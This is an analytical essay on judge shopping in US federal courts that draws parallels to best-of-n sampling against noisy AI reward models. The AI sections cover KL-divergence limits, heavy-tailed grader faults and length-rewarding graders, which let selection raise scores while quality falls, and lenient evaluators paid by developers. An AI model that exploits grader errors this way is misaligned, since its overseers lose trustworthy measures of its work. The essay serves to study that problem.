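When a plaintiff refiles the same complaint, its quality doesn't change, so none of the gain is real. Suppose ten judges would score the case differently only because of their offsets, which have a standard deviation of 1. A plaintiff who could see all ten scores and pick the highest would gain 1.54 without having a stronger case. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) calls the gain from picking the best of several options with the same true average "pure selection bias".

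With best-of-n, part of the gain is real because the answers differ in quality. As in GRPO, the grader's offset has no effect when one grader scores every answer. If redraws were forbidden, a developer would lose the 1.09 of real improvement in the example above, while the merit of a plaintiff's case would not change.

Even if the case has no more merit than before, a second draw may well lead to a fairer ruling if the first judge was unusually harsh. But the plaintiff stops when the ruling is favourable, whether or not it is correct, and the defendant has no matching right to draw again. The contrast is also less sharp if the plaintiff improves the complaint before refiling, because the complaint's quality then varies between draws.

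### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely to be the one people see. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a particular answer. If that answer is sampled, it wins when the other n − 1 samples all score below it, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. It also has n chances to be sampled, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. With 16 samples, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, and an answer with a median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

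The standard measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average natural logarithm of this factor over the answers that the new procedure gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. The average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which for the winning answer is −1/n. This gives:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, although researchers had long treated it as exact. In their simplest example, a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability. Selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693, however many samples the developer takes.

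The formula is nearly exact when the policy rarely gives the same answer twice, as with long answers. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the bound of Beirami and colleagues implies that for n = 16 the formula is at most 0.0005 too high.

The limit protects against very rare failures. If a policy gives some dangerous kind of answer once in a million times, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in a million, even if the grader gives such answers its highest score. Training has no comparable limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last update produced. According to Gao and colleagues, reaching a divergence of about 10 by best-of-n takes 60,000 samples per prompt.

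### When the assumptions fail

The even split between real and false gain relied on normal errors, independent draws, and errors unrelated to quality. Each of these can fail.

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a normal one. As a simple stand-in for such a distribution, suppose the grader from the equal-variance example has a fault that adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. An answer that triggers the fault always beats one that doesn't.

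| Answers sampled | Real gain without the fault | Real gain with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| 500 | 2.15 | 1.34 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

The fault hardly matters with ten samples, because it almost never occurs. With 10,000 samples, about ten answers trigger it and the highest-scoring of those ten wins, so the developer would have done better with 50 samples.

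A truly heavy tail is worse, because there is always a larger error to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold and then raises it. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality, the average quality of the kept answers falls back to that of an unselected answer. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently light tail, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. They also proved that with heavy-tailed errors a policy can reach a very high average score with almost no KL divergence, so a small divergence does not guarantee that quality has improved.

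Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Their largest samples contained 30,000 texts, too few to rule out a one-in-a-million fault. Capping the score prevents unlimited errors, but many answers may then tie at the top.

Correlated draws are less valuable than independent ones. If a court sends half of all refiled cases back to the original judge and draws a new judge for the rest, each refiling has a 15% chance of success instead of 30%. The chance of winning within three filings falls from 65.7% to 49.4%.

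When the answers come from one policy, the real gain depends on what they have in common, because a component that all the answers share can't affect which one wins. If all ten answers share half the variance of the error, error has less influence on the choice, and the real gain rises from 1.09 to 1.26. If they instead share half the variance of quality, perhaps because every answer contains the same misunderstanding, the real gain falls to 0.63.

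Selection does the most damage when the grader's error depends on the answer. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were always better. It learns to reward length, even after extra length stops helping. Padding may then lower quality but raise the error by more, so the score still rises. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.75, the highest-scoring of ten answers scores on average 2.18 above the mean, as in the equal-variance example. But the real share of the gain is −25%, so the selected answer is on average 0.54 worse than one picked at random. A developer who sees only the scores can't distinguish this case from the equal-variance one.

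## How do litigants choose a judge before they file?

In the example of a court with ten judges, a plaintiff who could pick the judge was certain to win. In several Texas towns, a plaintiff can legally pick the judge with a single filing by choosing the right courthouse.

### From a courthouse to a judge

A litigant first chooses a district, and venue law often gives someone suing the federal government several options. Until 1988, the plaintiff also had to show a connection to the particular division within the district, but Congress dropped that requirement, according to *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025) from the Brennan Center, which campaigns for random case assignment. Some districts still require such a connection under their own rules. In the others, a plaintiff who can sue in the district can file at any of its courthouses.

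The second half is local. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, which has seven divisions, the chief judge signs orders that name the judges for a division and set the percentage of new cases each judge gets. Under the court's *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), clerks in Dallas draw from ten judges, none of whom gets more than 12% of civil cases. Under its *Special Order No. 3-347* (2022), clerks in Fort Worth draw from three. Each of the other five divisions has a single judge.

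Suppose a plaintiff wants Reed O'Connor, the district's chief judge, whom George W. Bush appointed and who once tried to strike down the whole Affordable Care Act. The plaintiff's chances depend on the courthouse:

| Division | Who hears new civil cases | Chance of drawing O'Connor |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Ten judges | 5% |
| Fort Worth | O'Connor 45%, Pittman 45%, Means 10% | 45% |
| Wichita Falls | O'Connor | 100% |
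| Amarillo | Kacsmaryk | 0% |
| Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo | Hendrix | 0% |

By the formula for repeated draws, a plaintiff would have to file 12 times in Dallas to match the chance that one filing in Fort Worth gives. A plaintiff who files in Wichita Falls can be certain which judge will get the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas tells the public that each civil case goes to a judge "by random draw", but in five of its seven divisions, including Wichita Falls, only one judge is in the draw.

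Some law professors have proposed that no judge should have more than a 50% chance of getting any given case. Fort Worth already meets that standard, yet 90% of its civil cases go to either O'Connor or Mark Pittman, a Trump appointee. A plaintiff who would be happy with either of them can file there almost as confidently as in a division with one judge, so a 50% cap would do little to deter them.

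A court can also change the percentages overnight. Under the court's *Second Amended Special Order No. 3-345*, Judge Wes Hendrix received 67% of the civil cases in Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo, and Judge Sam Cummings received the other 33%. Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* (2025) reports that a new order on the last day of 2024 assigned every case in those divisions to Hendrix, so plaintiffs who filed there afterwards knew in advance which judge they would get.

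A chief judge can also order that cases be spread among more judges. In the neighbouring Eastern District of Texas, Chief Judge Amos Mazzant told The Texas Lawbook in 2025 that he and another judge had each cut their share of cases in the busy Sherman division to 33%, leaving 34% for four other judges. One drawback was having to find courtrooms for visiting judges.

A defendant who thinks the case belongs elsewhere can ask for a transfer, but the judge the plaintiff chose decides the request. The Brennan Center says this decision is hard to appeal. It gives two examples of lawsuits with little connection to Amarillo. The Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, an anti-abortion organisation based in Tennessee, incorporated in Amarillo and then sued there to challenge the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. Donald Trump, who lived in Florida, sued the New York broadcaster CBS in Amarillo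 over an interview, on the ground that some people in the town had watched it.

The Alliance's suit went to Matthew Kacsmaryk, who had worked as a lawyer for conservative Christian causes before Trump appointed him. In 2023 he suspended the drug's approval nationwide. The Supreme Court put his ruling on hold and eventually dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not suffered the kind of harm that gives someone standing to sue.

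### Texas and the Victoria division

The state of Texas has used single-judge divisions more systematically than anyone else. According to The Texas Tribune's *Under Trump, Texas' foot soldiers became federal judges* (2023), the state began filing strategically in the last years of the Obama administration, when its only solid option was Judge O'Connor. Trump appointed judges in seven single-judge divisions in Texas during his first term, so the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had many more judges to choose from when Joe Biden took office in 2021.

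By early 2022, Paxton had filed 20 suits against the Biden administration, 13 of them in single-judge divisions, The New Republic reported. The Justice Department made a fuller count in March 2023, when it asked a court to transfer one of the cases. According to that count, reproduced in Law&Crime's *The federal judiciary is trying to put a stop to 'judge shopping'*, Texas had filed 28 suits against the federal government in the state's federal courts, all in seven divisions. Eighteen were in Victoria, Amarillo, Galveston and Midland, four divisions where a suit was certain to go to a particular judge. At least seven were in Victoria.

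This count comes from the party that wanted the case moved, but the filing locations are public record and hard to explain by convenience. None of the 28 suits was filed in Houston, Dallas, San Antonio or Austin, where the attorney general has his office. The ten suits outside single-judge divisions were filed in Lubbock, Tyler and Fort Worth, where only a few judges shared the cases.

Texas also filed in Victoria, a small city near the Gulf coast whose civil cases went to Drew Tipton, another Trump appointee. When the choice of Victoria came up in court, the state's lawyers didn't cite convenience, and one told Tipton that Texas had filed there "because of our experience with you".

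That remark may have been about Tipton's rulings, since he had already blocked the Biden administration's priorities for immigration enforcement, though lawyers may also like a judge for being prompt and well prepared. The Supreme Court later overturned that ruling. Tipton refused to transfer the case. Paxton's office called the accusation of judge shopping a "baseless smear".

The filings show what the state's lawyers expected of these judges, though not how judges in Houston would have ruled, since those judges never got the cases. The state might have won some of the cases anywhere. But if its lawyers had thought most judges would agree with them, they would have had little reason to avoid every large city in Texas.

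A later reversal doesn't cancel the advantage of choosing a favourable judge. A plaintiff who wants to stop a federal programme may still delay it by a year or more. The trial judge also decides which evidence to admit and whom to believe, and appeals courts rarely revisit those decisions.

The Brennan Center adds that a plaintiff who doesn't know which judge will hear the case has a reason to moderate its claims so that they might persuade any of several judges. If the plaintiff knows the judge, it can make less moderate claims aimed at that judge alone.

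### The Justice Department files in north Texas

The federal government, which was the defendant in these cases under Biden and complained about them, has become a plaintiff in the same courthouses under Trump. Mattathias Schwartz described the change in a New York Times report, *How Trump's Policy Agenda Runs Through One Federal Court, in Texas*, published around the start of September 2026. He told KERA News, in *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026), that when the administration loses, it attacks individual judges for wielding too much power, but that it complains much less, if at all, when a judge in north Texas uses the same power in its favour.

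One of these cases concerned a hospital about 1,500 miles away. In July 2025 the Justice Department subpoenaed Rhode Island Hospital for records about its treatment of minors with gender dysphoria, and the hospital refused to comply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Transgender Subpoena Leads To Transdistrict Struggle* (2026) reports that on April 30, 2026, the department asked the federal court in northern Texas to enforce the subpoena, and that O'Connor granted the request the same day, giving the hospital two weeks to hand over the records.

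The hospital objected that Texas was the wrong venue, but the law on such subpoenas lets the government go to any court in whose area "the investigation is carried on". O'Connor accepted an official's sealed statement, which the hospital could not see, that prosecutors in northern Texas were exercising substantial control over the investigation and that several of its subjects were there.

This kind of venue rule is unusually easy to exploit. An ordinary plaintiff has to find an existing connection between the dispute and the district, but the government can create one by giving the work to its office in the district it prefers.

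In May a Rhode Island judge, Mary McElroy, ruled that the hospital did not have to comply. The New Republic's *Federal Judge Blasts "Untrustworthy" DOJ Over Gender-Affirming Care* quotes her finding that the department had misled both courts and had sought out "a distant forum that DOJ deems friendly to its political positions". She added that every other court to review the department's tactics had rejected them. *Trump's DOJ Lost in Five Cities* (Fanone, 2026), a commentator's partisan summary of the Times report, lists judges in Boston, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Seattle who had rejected or sharply limited similar demands.

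The case allows a rare direct comparison of two judges, but they ruled on different information. O'Connor granted the petition on the day it arrived, before the hospital had responded, while McElroy heard from the hospital and from a state official who represents children. Some of the difference between the judges may come from this. But a plaintiff who can choose a judge willing to rule within hours can also limit how much that judge hears from the other side.

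In two other cases, both sides wanted the same outcome. On June 4, 2025, the Justice Department sued Texas in Wichita Falls over a state law that let some immigrants without legal status pay in-state university tuition. Within hours, ProPublica reported, Paxton, whose job was to defend the law, joined the department in asking the court to block it. According to Bloomberg Law, the legislature had ended its session two days earlier without acting on a bill to end in-state tuition for these students. After the suit, they could no longer pay the in-state rate.

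A year later the parties swapped places, and Texas sued the Justice Department in Wichita Falls over a Biden-era rule that allowed immigration judges to shelve deportation cases indefinitely. According to the court timestamps reported in Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours*, Texas filed its complaint at 1:51 p.m., both sides asked for the same ruling at 2:59, and O'Connor annulled the rule at 6:29. He also barred future administrations from issuing a similar rule unless a statute expressly allowed it.

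Monica Haymond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said friendly settlements of this kind go back to the Carter administration, but she called the speed and breadth of this one unusual. The ordinary safeguards against a badly chosen judge depend on an opponent who will contest the venue and appeal the ruling. If both parties want the same judge, nobody in the case has a reason to do either. Random assignment might still have produced a judge who asked for an opponent.

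A suit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had set off the latest debate over judge shopping by October 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate*. ABC News' *Federal Trade Commission sues leading transgender health group* (2026) reported that the FTC and four states sued the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), which publishes treatment guidelines, in June. They filed in the Northern District of Texas and accused WPATH of making misleading claims about the safety and effectiveness of gender care for minors.

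WPATH had asked the court to dismiss or transfer the case. The court denied those motions as moot after the plaintiffs filed a new version of their complaint in August, according to Mondaq's *State Amici Warn FTC-led Suit Against WPATH Could Reshape Clinical Guidelines Oversight* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether the first version belonged in Texas. At the end of September, the FTC was still arguing that the suit should continue (Brewer, *FTC Asks Texas Court To Keep Trans Health Suit Intact*, 2026).

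The FTC's connection to Texas is stronger than the one in the hospital case because Texas is one of the plaintiffs. Whether the plaintiffs shopped for a judge, and not only for a district, depends on how much their choice of division limited which judges could be assigned the case.

Opponents of the Trump administration forum shop too. NewsNation's *Biden, Obama-appointed judges oversee bulk of Trump cases* counted 107 suits against the administration in Washington, D.C., 23 in Massachusetts and 19 in Maryland. The Washington figure is weak evidence of shopping, since most federal agencies have their headquarters there. Suits in Boston, Seattle and San Francisco are harder to explain that way. Plaintiffs who file in those courts improve their odds but can still draw an unwelcome judge, since Republican presidents had appointed 63 (28%) of the 224 judges in NewsNation's breakdown. A plaintiff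 who wants O'Connor can avoid that risk by filing in Wichita Falls.

### Waco and Houston

In 2024, the federal judiciary's policymaking body recommended random assignment for politically important cases. James Ho, a federal appeals judge in Texas, objected that reformers should look first at the "bankruptcy and patent dockets", according to Above the Law, a legal news site that strongly disagrees with him. Judges and courts had actively tried to attract cases to those dockets.

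Alan Albright, the Waco judge who promoted his court to patent lawyers, had practised patent law before he joined the bench in 2018. A patent owner can sue a company in a district where the company has a regular place of business and has allegedly infringed the patent. Many technology companies have offices in Austin, which is in the same district as Waco, so patent owners could sue them in Waco and be sure of getting Albright. He offered early trial dates and seldom paused a case while the Patent Office reconsidered whether the patent was valid. Both practices tend to help patent owners, because a defendant facing an early and expensive trial is under pressure to settle.

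The New Republic reports that the appeals court for patent cases rebuked Albright in 2021 for refusing to transfer suits to places more convenient for the parties. His outreach to lawyers included a talk titled "Why You Should File Your Next Patent Case Across the Street From the 'Hey ...", a reference to a candy shop near his courthouse.

Lawyers filed more than 1,400 patent cases in Waco in about three years, more than in the previous 35 years combined. Toward the end of 2021, Judge Albright had nearly 900 of them, roughly a quarter of all patent cases in the country. The United States has more than 600 active federal trial judges, so he had about 150 times an even share.

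Senators Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, complained to Chief Justice John Roberts in November 2021 that competition for cases could lead judges to behave improperly in order to attract and keep litigants. On July 25, 2022, Orlando Garcia, chief judge of the Western District of Texas, ordered clerks to assign new patent cases from Waco at random to judges throughout the district, according to Klemchuk's *WDTX Issues New Order Assigning Patent Cases in Waco Division*. Law360's *New WDTX Top Judge Keeps Random Patent Suit Distribution* reported that his successor kept the arrangement.

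About a dozen judges now shared the cases. If they took equal shares, a patent owner's chance of getting Albright fell from 100% to about 8%. His share of cases would therefore have fallen even if patent owners had kept filing in Waco at the same rate. The Brennan Center cites the steep drop in his share as proof that such measures work, but a better test is whether patent owners stopped filing there.

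Even a fall in filings would not show why plaintiffs had chosen Waco, because the order removed several attractions at once. Patent lawyers at the Waco firm Naman Howell noted in *New WDTX Order Begins Assigning Patent Cases Filed in Waco to Judges* that the district had no common rules for patent cases and that judges in some divisions already had very heavy criminal dockets. Filing statistics would not distinguish plaintiffs who left because of slower trials and less experienced judges from those who left because the new judges were less generous.

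Large companies have even more freedom when they file for bankruptcy. A company can file wherever an affiliate already has a bankruptcy case, and the affiliate may be small and new. For years, the bankruptcy court for the Southern District of Texas sent its large, complex cases to a panel of only two judges in Houston. Companies that filed such cases there knew they would get one of those two judges, and the court became one of the country's leading courts for large bankruptcies.

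One of the two, David Jones, resigned in October 2023 after his secret relationship with a bankruptcy lawyer became public. Her firm had appeared regularly in his court, and he had approved its fees. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, then tried to make the firm return fees from many cases. The court reassigned Jones's cases but kept a small panel. A judge in an ordinary court might have had the same conflict of interest, but the panel had sent Jones far more of the country's largest bankruptcies.

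The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas instead assigns such cases by rotation. Under its *General Order 2025-03* (2025), clerks give each reorganisation with assets or debts above $50 million to the next judge in a division's rotation. This balances the judges' workloads, which is its stated purpose. Unlike a lottery, though, a rotation lets anyone who knows whose turn is next predict the assignment, so a company that isn't in a hurry could wait for the judge it wants. Rotating AI graders, as Zhu and colleagues propose, avoids this risk if the policy can't control when its answer arrives.

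### Forum selling

Waco and Houston fit Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly's theory in *Forum Selling* (2016) that forum shopping can create differences between courts, because some judges will change how they run their courts to attract cases. Most criticism of forum shopping concerns litigants who exploit differences that already exist.

Some judges want more cases, or more interesting ones. A famous docket brings prestige, and visiting lawyers bring money to local hotels, restaurants and law firms. Because the plaintiff alone decides where to file, a judge competing for cases will tend to lean towards plaintiffs, mostly through procedural decisions such as how fast the case moves, how much evidence the defendant must hand over, and whether the defendant can end the case before trial or move it elsewhere. Appeals courts have less control over these decisions than over a judge's reading of the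 law.

Klerman and Reilly's main example is the Eastern District of Texas, where plaintiffs filed more than a quarter of the country's patent suits in 2014, before Waco's rise. Even a few judges behaving this way can have a large effect. Suppose plaintiffs win 50% of their cases before 99% of judges and 80% before the remaining 1%. If cases were spread evenly, plaintiffs would win 50.3% of them. If the generous 1% of judges attract a quarter of all cases, plaintiffs win 57.5%, even though no judge has changed.

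A judge may have a crowded docket because they favor plaintiffs or because they are quick and know the subject, which defendants may also prefer. Looking at changes that help only the party who chooses the court would help distinguish these explanations. Early trial dates are ambiguous, since an innocent defendant may also want a quick end to the case. Refusing to move a suit to a clearly more convenient place is harder to defend. Contracts provide another check, because both sides agree on a court before they know who will sue. A court that attracts cases only when the plaintiff chooses alone is probably offering something that defendants dislike.

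Klerman and Reilly's argument doesn't apply to a grader inside a training run. A reward model with fixed weights doesn't receive more answers to score by scoring generously, and it would gain nothing if it did. Its leniency comes from its training data.

Developers' choices alone can produce a similar result, even if the grader has no motive. If several teams make the mistake described earlier and choose graders by how much best-of-n raises the scores those graders give, error-prone graders will become more common. A team can avoid this by comparing its graders with a held-out check, a measure of correctness that it never uses for training or selection.

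An outside company that tests models for a fee is much more like a court that wants more cases. If the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, the evaluator has a reason to favour the developer. This resembles another of Klerman and Reilly's examples, internet domain name disputes, in which the trademark owner who complains chooses the arbitration organisation that will hear the case.

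The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

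How far this applies to AI depends on what the developer wants from the test. A lenient evaluator hurts a developer that wants to find and fix faults before release, but may help one that needs a certificate for customers or regulators, at least until the faults come to light. Leniency can also damage the evaluator's reputation, but that risk is a weak restraint if outsiders can't check its work.

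### The case for letting plaintiffs choose

American law has long favoured the plaintiff's choice of court. In *Gulf Oil v. Gilbert* (1947), the Supreme Court wrote that judges should rarely disturb it unless the balance of convenience strongly favours the defendant. Someone has to decide where a case begins, and the person bringing it is a natural choice. Taking the decision away from plaintiffs wouldn't end forum shopping, because defendants also have favourite courts and ask for transfers to them.

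Convenience matters in a district as large as northern Texas, where Amarillo is about 350 miles from Dallas. If clerks assigned every case in the district by a single lottery, an Amarillo rancher suing over a road accident might have to travel across the state with all the witnesses, unless the judge travelled instead. A local judge may also know the area better. These are good reasons for the rancher to file in Amarillo, but they don't apply to a Tennessee organisation that incorporated there shortly before it sued.

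Speed matters too. A federal judge told Congress in 2020 that civil cases took a little over two years on average to reach trial, and often three or four years in overworked courts. Some plaintiffs may choose a court mainly to avoid that wait, but they would then be equally willing to file in a quick court with an unsympathetic judge.

Expertise is the strongest argument for a court like Albright's. Patent cases are technical, and a judge who has handled hundreds of them will probably make fewer mistakes than one who sees two a year. But a district could train several judges and assign patent cases among them at random, so that plaintiffs couldn't choose the judge. The Waco lawyers suggested common patent rules for the whole district and a shared pool of technical advisers for judges with less experience.

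Defenders of single-judge divisions also cite local control. Edith Jones, another federal appeals judge in Texas, argued that the 2024 recommendation appeared to conflict with the statute that lets district courts divide up their own cases. Her argument is about who may change the rules, so a district court could accept it and still decide to assign cases at random among more judges.

Litigants therefore keep most of the benefits of choosing a court even when cases are assigned randomly among its judges. The Brennan Center compares the difference between choosing a court and choosing a judge to jury selection, where a prosecutor may strike some people from a randomly selected pool but may not handpick the jurors. Random assignment conflicts with access to a nearby court only where a single judge sits within reasonable distance. Even there, a district can draw from a wider group of judges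 only for suits that seek to block a state or national policy, and leave the rancher's road accident case with the judge in Amarillo.

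## What happens when litigants refile until they draw another judge?

A plaintiff who dislikes the judge in Wichita Falls gains nothing by refiling there, because the same judge would get the new case. Where judges are assigned randomly, plaintiffs can't pick one in advance, but refiling can get them a different one. If dropping a case is easy, this gives them a reason to try again when they dislike the judge they were assigned.

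Dropping a case and refiling it is very easy in federal court. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff end a case by filing a notice at any time before the defendant answers the complaint or asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The plaintiff needs no reason or permission, and usually knows the judge's name well before the defendant responds. The dismissal is normally "without prejudice", which means the plaintiff can sue again.

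Rule 41 also limits refiling. If the plaintiff has already dismissed a case based on the same claim, a second notice of dismissal counts as a final judgment against the plaintiff, who then can't bring the claim again. A plaintiff who uses these notices to get a new judge therefore has two draws and must accept the second. If three in ten judges are favourable, the second draw raises the chance of getting one from 30% to 51%.

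A second draw helps a plaintiff who wants to avoid one judge much more than a plaintiff who wants to reach one. In a court with ten judges, a plaintiff who wants a particular judge raises the chance of getting that judge from 10% to 19%, while a plaintiff who wants to avoid a particular judge cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. The two-dismissal rule therefore does little to stop a plaintiff from avoiding a single judge.

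### Dropping the defendants instead of the case

Trademark owners who bring "Schedule A" cases against online sellers in Chicago seek new judges in a way that may avoid the two-dismissal rule. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can sue several defendants together only if the claims against them share a legal or factual question and arise from the same series of events. Some Chicago judges accept large groups of apparently unrelated sellers, while others make combining them almost impossible, according to *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme*, a post on the blog of Eric Goldman, a law professor and persistent critic of these suits.

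Filing fees depend heavily on whether the judge lets a plaintiff sue many sellers in one case. If each new case costs $400 to file, suing 100 sellers separately costs $40,000, while suing them all again in one new case costs $400.

A plaintiff who draws an unwelcome judge can amend the complaint to drop all but one seller, then sue the others again in the hope of drawing a different judge. Fackrell calls this "defendant pinching", after a form of cheating at roulette in which a player reduces a bet once it is clear where the ball will land.

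The wording of the two-dismissal rule doesn't seem to cover sellers dropped through an amended complaint. The rule applies when a plaintiff dismisses an "action", and after the amendment the action continues against the remaining seller. On that reading, a plaintiff could drop the same sellers and sue them again any number of times. Federal courts disagree about whether Rule 41 covers removing one defendant from a larger case, so a seller could argue that each removal should count as a dismissal, but sellers in these cases rarely appear in court.

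Marshall Amplification, which makes guitar amplifiers, used this method until a judge stopped it. According to the law firm Leydig (2026), Marshall sued nine sellers, drew Judge John Robert Blakey, and then dropped eight of the sellers from the suit. Blakey found that Marshall had already backed down three times on whether these sellers belonged in one suit, twice before Judge Alexakis and once before Judge Chang. He called the strategy "an egregious form of forum shopping" and, on January 12, 2026, dismissed the case with prejudice, so Marshall can't bring it again.

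Blakey's reasoning also counters the plaintiffs' usual defence that they are only adapting to judges' different views on joinder. He wrote that if Marshall had a good-faith basis for combining the sellers, it could have argued for it before any of the earlier judges and appealed if it lost. Instead it "cut and ran" and asked another judge to decide the same question.

An appeal would have been slow, and a company suing sellers who can close their shops overnight has reason to avoid one. But refiling to draw another judge helps prolong the disagreement among judges over when sellers belong in one suit. If plaintiffs appealed, a higher court could settle that question, and plaintiffs would then have much less reason to care which judge they drew.

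Goldman's blog calls the punishment anemic and argues that a finding of wilful abuse should automatically lead to a referral to the state bar. The dismissal's effect on Marshall depends on which sellers it covers. If it covers only the seller still in the case, Marshall can sue the other eight again.

Other brands may have taken the ruling more seriously. Marc Jacobs and Supreme dropped similar cases on the same day, according to The Fashion Law's *How a Guitar Amp Case Is Rewriting Retail's Anti-Counterfeiting Playbook* (2026). But a plaintiff who wanted another judge would also start by dropping the case, so the withdrawals alone don't show that the brands gave up. Fackrell reports that some plaintiffs now remove all but one seller from a case, wait a while, and then dismiss the last one too. Because so many of the filings are sealed, she can't tell whether or how they sue again.

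The cases that end in sanctions are probably a poor guide to how common redrawing is. If half the judges in a court accepted large groups of sellers, a plaintiff who kept refiling would have a 15 in 16 chance of drawing one of them within four tries, and that judge would have little reason to look for the plaintiff's earlier cases.

In another Chicago case, Judge Tharp imposed a harsher penalty. *SAD Scheme Lawyers Sanctioned for Judge-Shopping* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he ordered the plaintiff to pay attorneys' fees, likely tens of thousands of dollars. He also dismissed with prejudice the sellers whom the plaintiff had sued in more than one case. He justified the severity by noting that courts rarely detect such refilings. If judges caught one in ten, a $50,000 penalty would cost the plaintiff only $5,000 per refiling on average. Dismissing the overlapping sellers is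 a better deterrent because it takes away what the plaintiff hoped to gain from a new judge.

Stricter judges in one court can also lead plaintiffs to file in another. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes Schedule A plaintiffs moving from Illinois to New Jersey, where the chief judge had issued a standing order on such litigation in September 2025.

### Thirteen complaints and a judge's nephew

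Geoffrey Fieger, a plaintiffs' lawyer, filed 13 nearly identical complaints in one federal district without waiting for an unfavorable assignment, then dismissed all but the one assigned to the judge he preferred. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama recounts the case in *Boe v. Marshall* (2025).

If three in ten judges are favourable, 13 independent draws produce at least one favourable judge 99% of the time. If the lawyer wants one particular judge out of 20, the chance is still 49%. Filing all the complaints at once also saves the weeks a plaintiff loses by refiling one at a time, and the lawyer can compare all the draws before giving any up. This is the closest of the ways to redraw a judge to best-of-n, except that Fieger was choosing among judges, not among complaints, which were nearly the same.

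The district's chief judge appointed a panel of three judges to consider the matter and an independent lawyer to prosecute it. The panel publicly reprimanded Fieger and ordered him to pay a penalty, costs and attorneys' fees. In *In re Fieger* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the sanctions. The case was unusually easy to prove because Fieger had boasted in public about what he had done.

Defendants can't dismiss a case, but they can try to force the judge off it. In a race discrimination suit against the telephone company BellSouth, the plaintiffs marked their case as related to one that Chief Judge U.W. Clemon already had, and the clerks assigned it to him. Eleven days later, Clemon's nephew joined BellSouth's legal team. Federal law requires judges to step aside when a close relative is a lawyer in the case, and Clemon had already given up many cases because his nephew appeared in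 them. Another judge found that BellSouth had hired the nephew to force Clemon off the case, and removed the nephew instead. In 2003 the appeals court refused to reverse that decision.

Courts generally refuse to replace a judge automatically when a litigant sues or threatens that judge. Otherwise, a defendant could threaten one judge after another until the case was randomly assigned to one the defendant found acceptable.

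### New plaintiffs in Alabama

Lawyers can also try for a different judge by refiling with new clients. In April 2022, Alabama made it a felony to treat transgender minors for gender dysphoria with puberty blockers or hormones. Two teams of civil-rights lawyers rushed to challenge the law before it took effect on May 8.

One team sued in the Northern District of Alabama, and its case eventually went to Judge Annemarie Axon, whom one of the lawyers considered "a favorable draw". The other team sued in the neighbouring Middle District. The chief judge there transferred the case to the Northern District, where a single judge could hear both, and it was randomly assigned to Judge Liles Burke, a Trump appointee. The lawyers expected Axon to take both cases because hers was older. But she was in a long criminal trial, and at 4:41 p.m. on Friday, April 15, she transferred her case to Burke. By 6:33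 p.m. both teams had dismissed their cases.

The following Tuesday, the first team of lawyers sued again in the Middle District with new plaintiffs. The clerks drew a different judge, but the next day the court reassigned the case to Burke because he had presided over the earlier cases. On May 13 he blocked the bans on puberty blockers and hormones, granting everything the lawyers were still asking for.

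After the team discussed Burke, one lawyer had the impression that its chances before him were "slim to none". His ruling shows how badly lawyers can misjudge a judge, though one ruling can't establish how he would decide such cases in general. The redraw also took several days when time was short, and the injunction came five days after the law had taken effect.

Three judges, one from each of Alabama's federal districts, then investigated 39 lawyers and in October 2023 found that 11 had tried to evade random assignment. They sent the matter to Burke, the judge the lawyers had tried to avoid. In February 2025 he reprimanded Melody Eagan and Jeffrey Doss, removed them from the case and reported them to the state bar. He fined a third lawyer, Carl Charles, $5,000 for false testimony about a phone call, and referred him to federal prosecutors. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ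 rights lawyers for the malignant practice* quotes Burke's finding that the three had "refused to accept responsibility or apologize sincerely".

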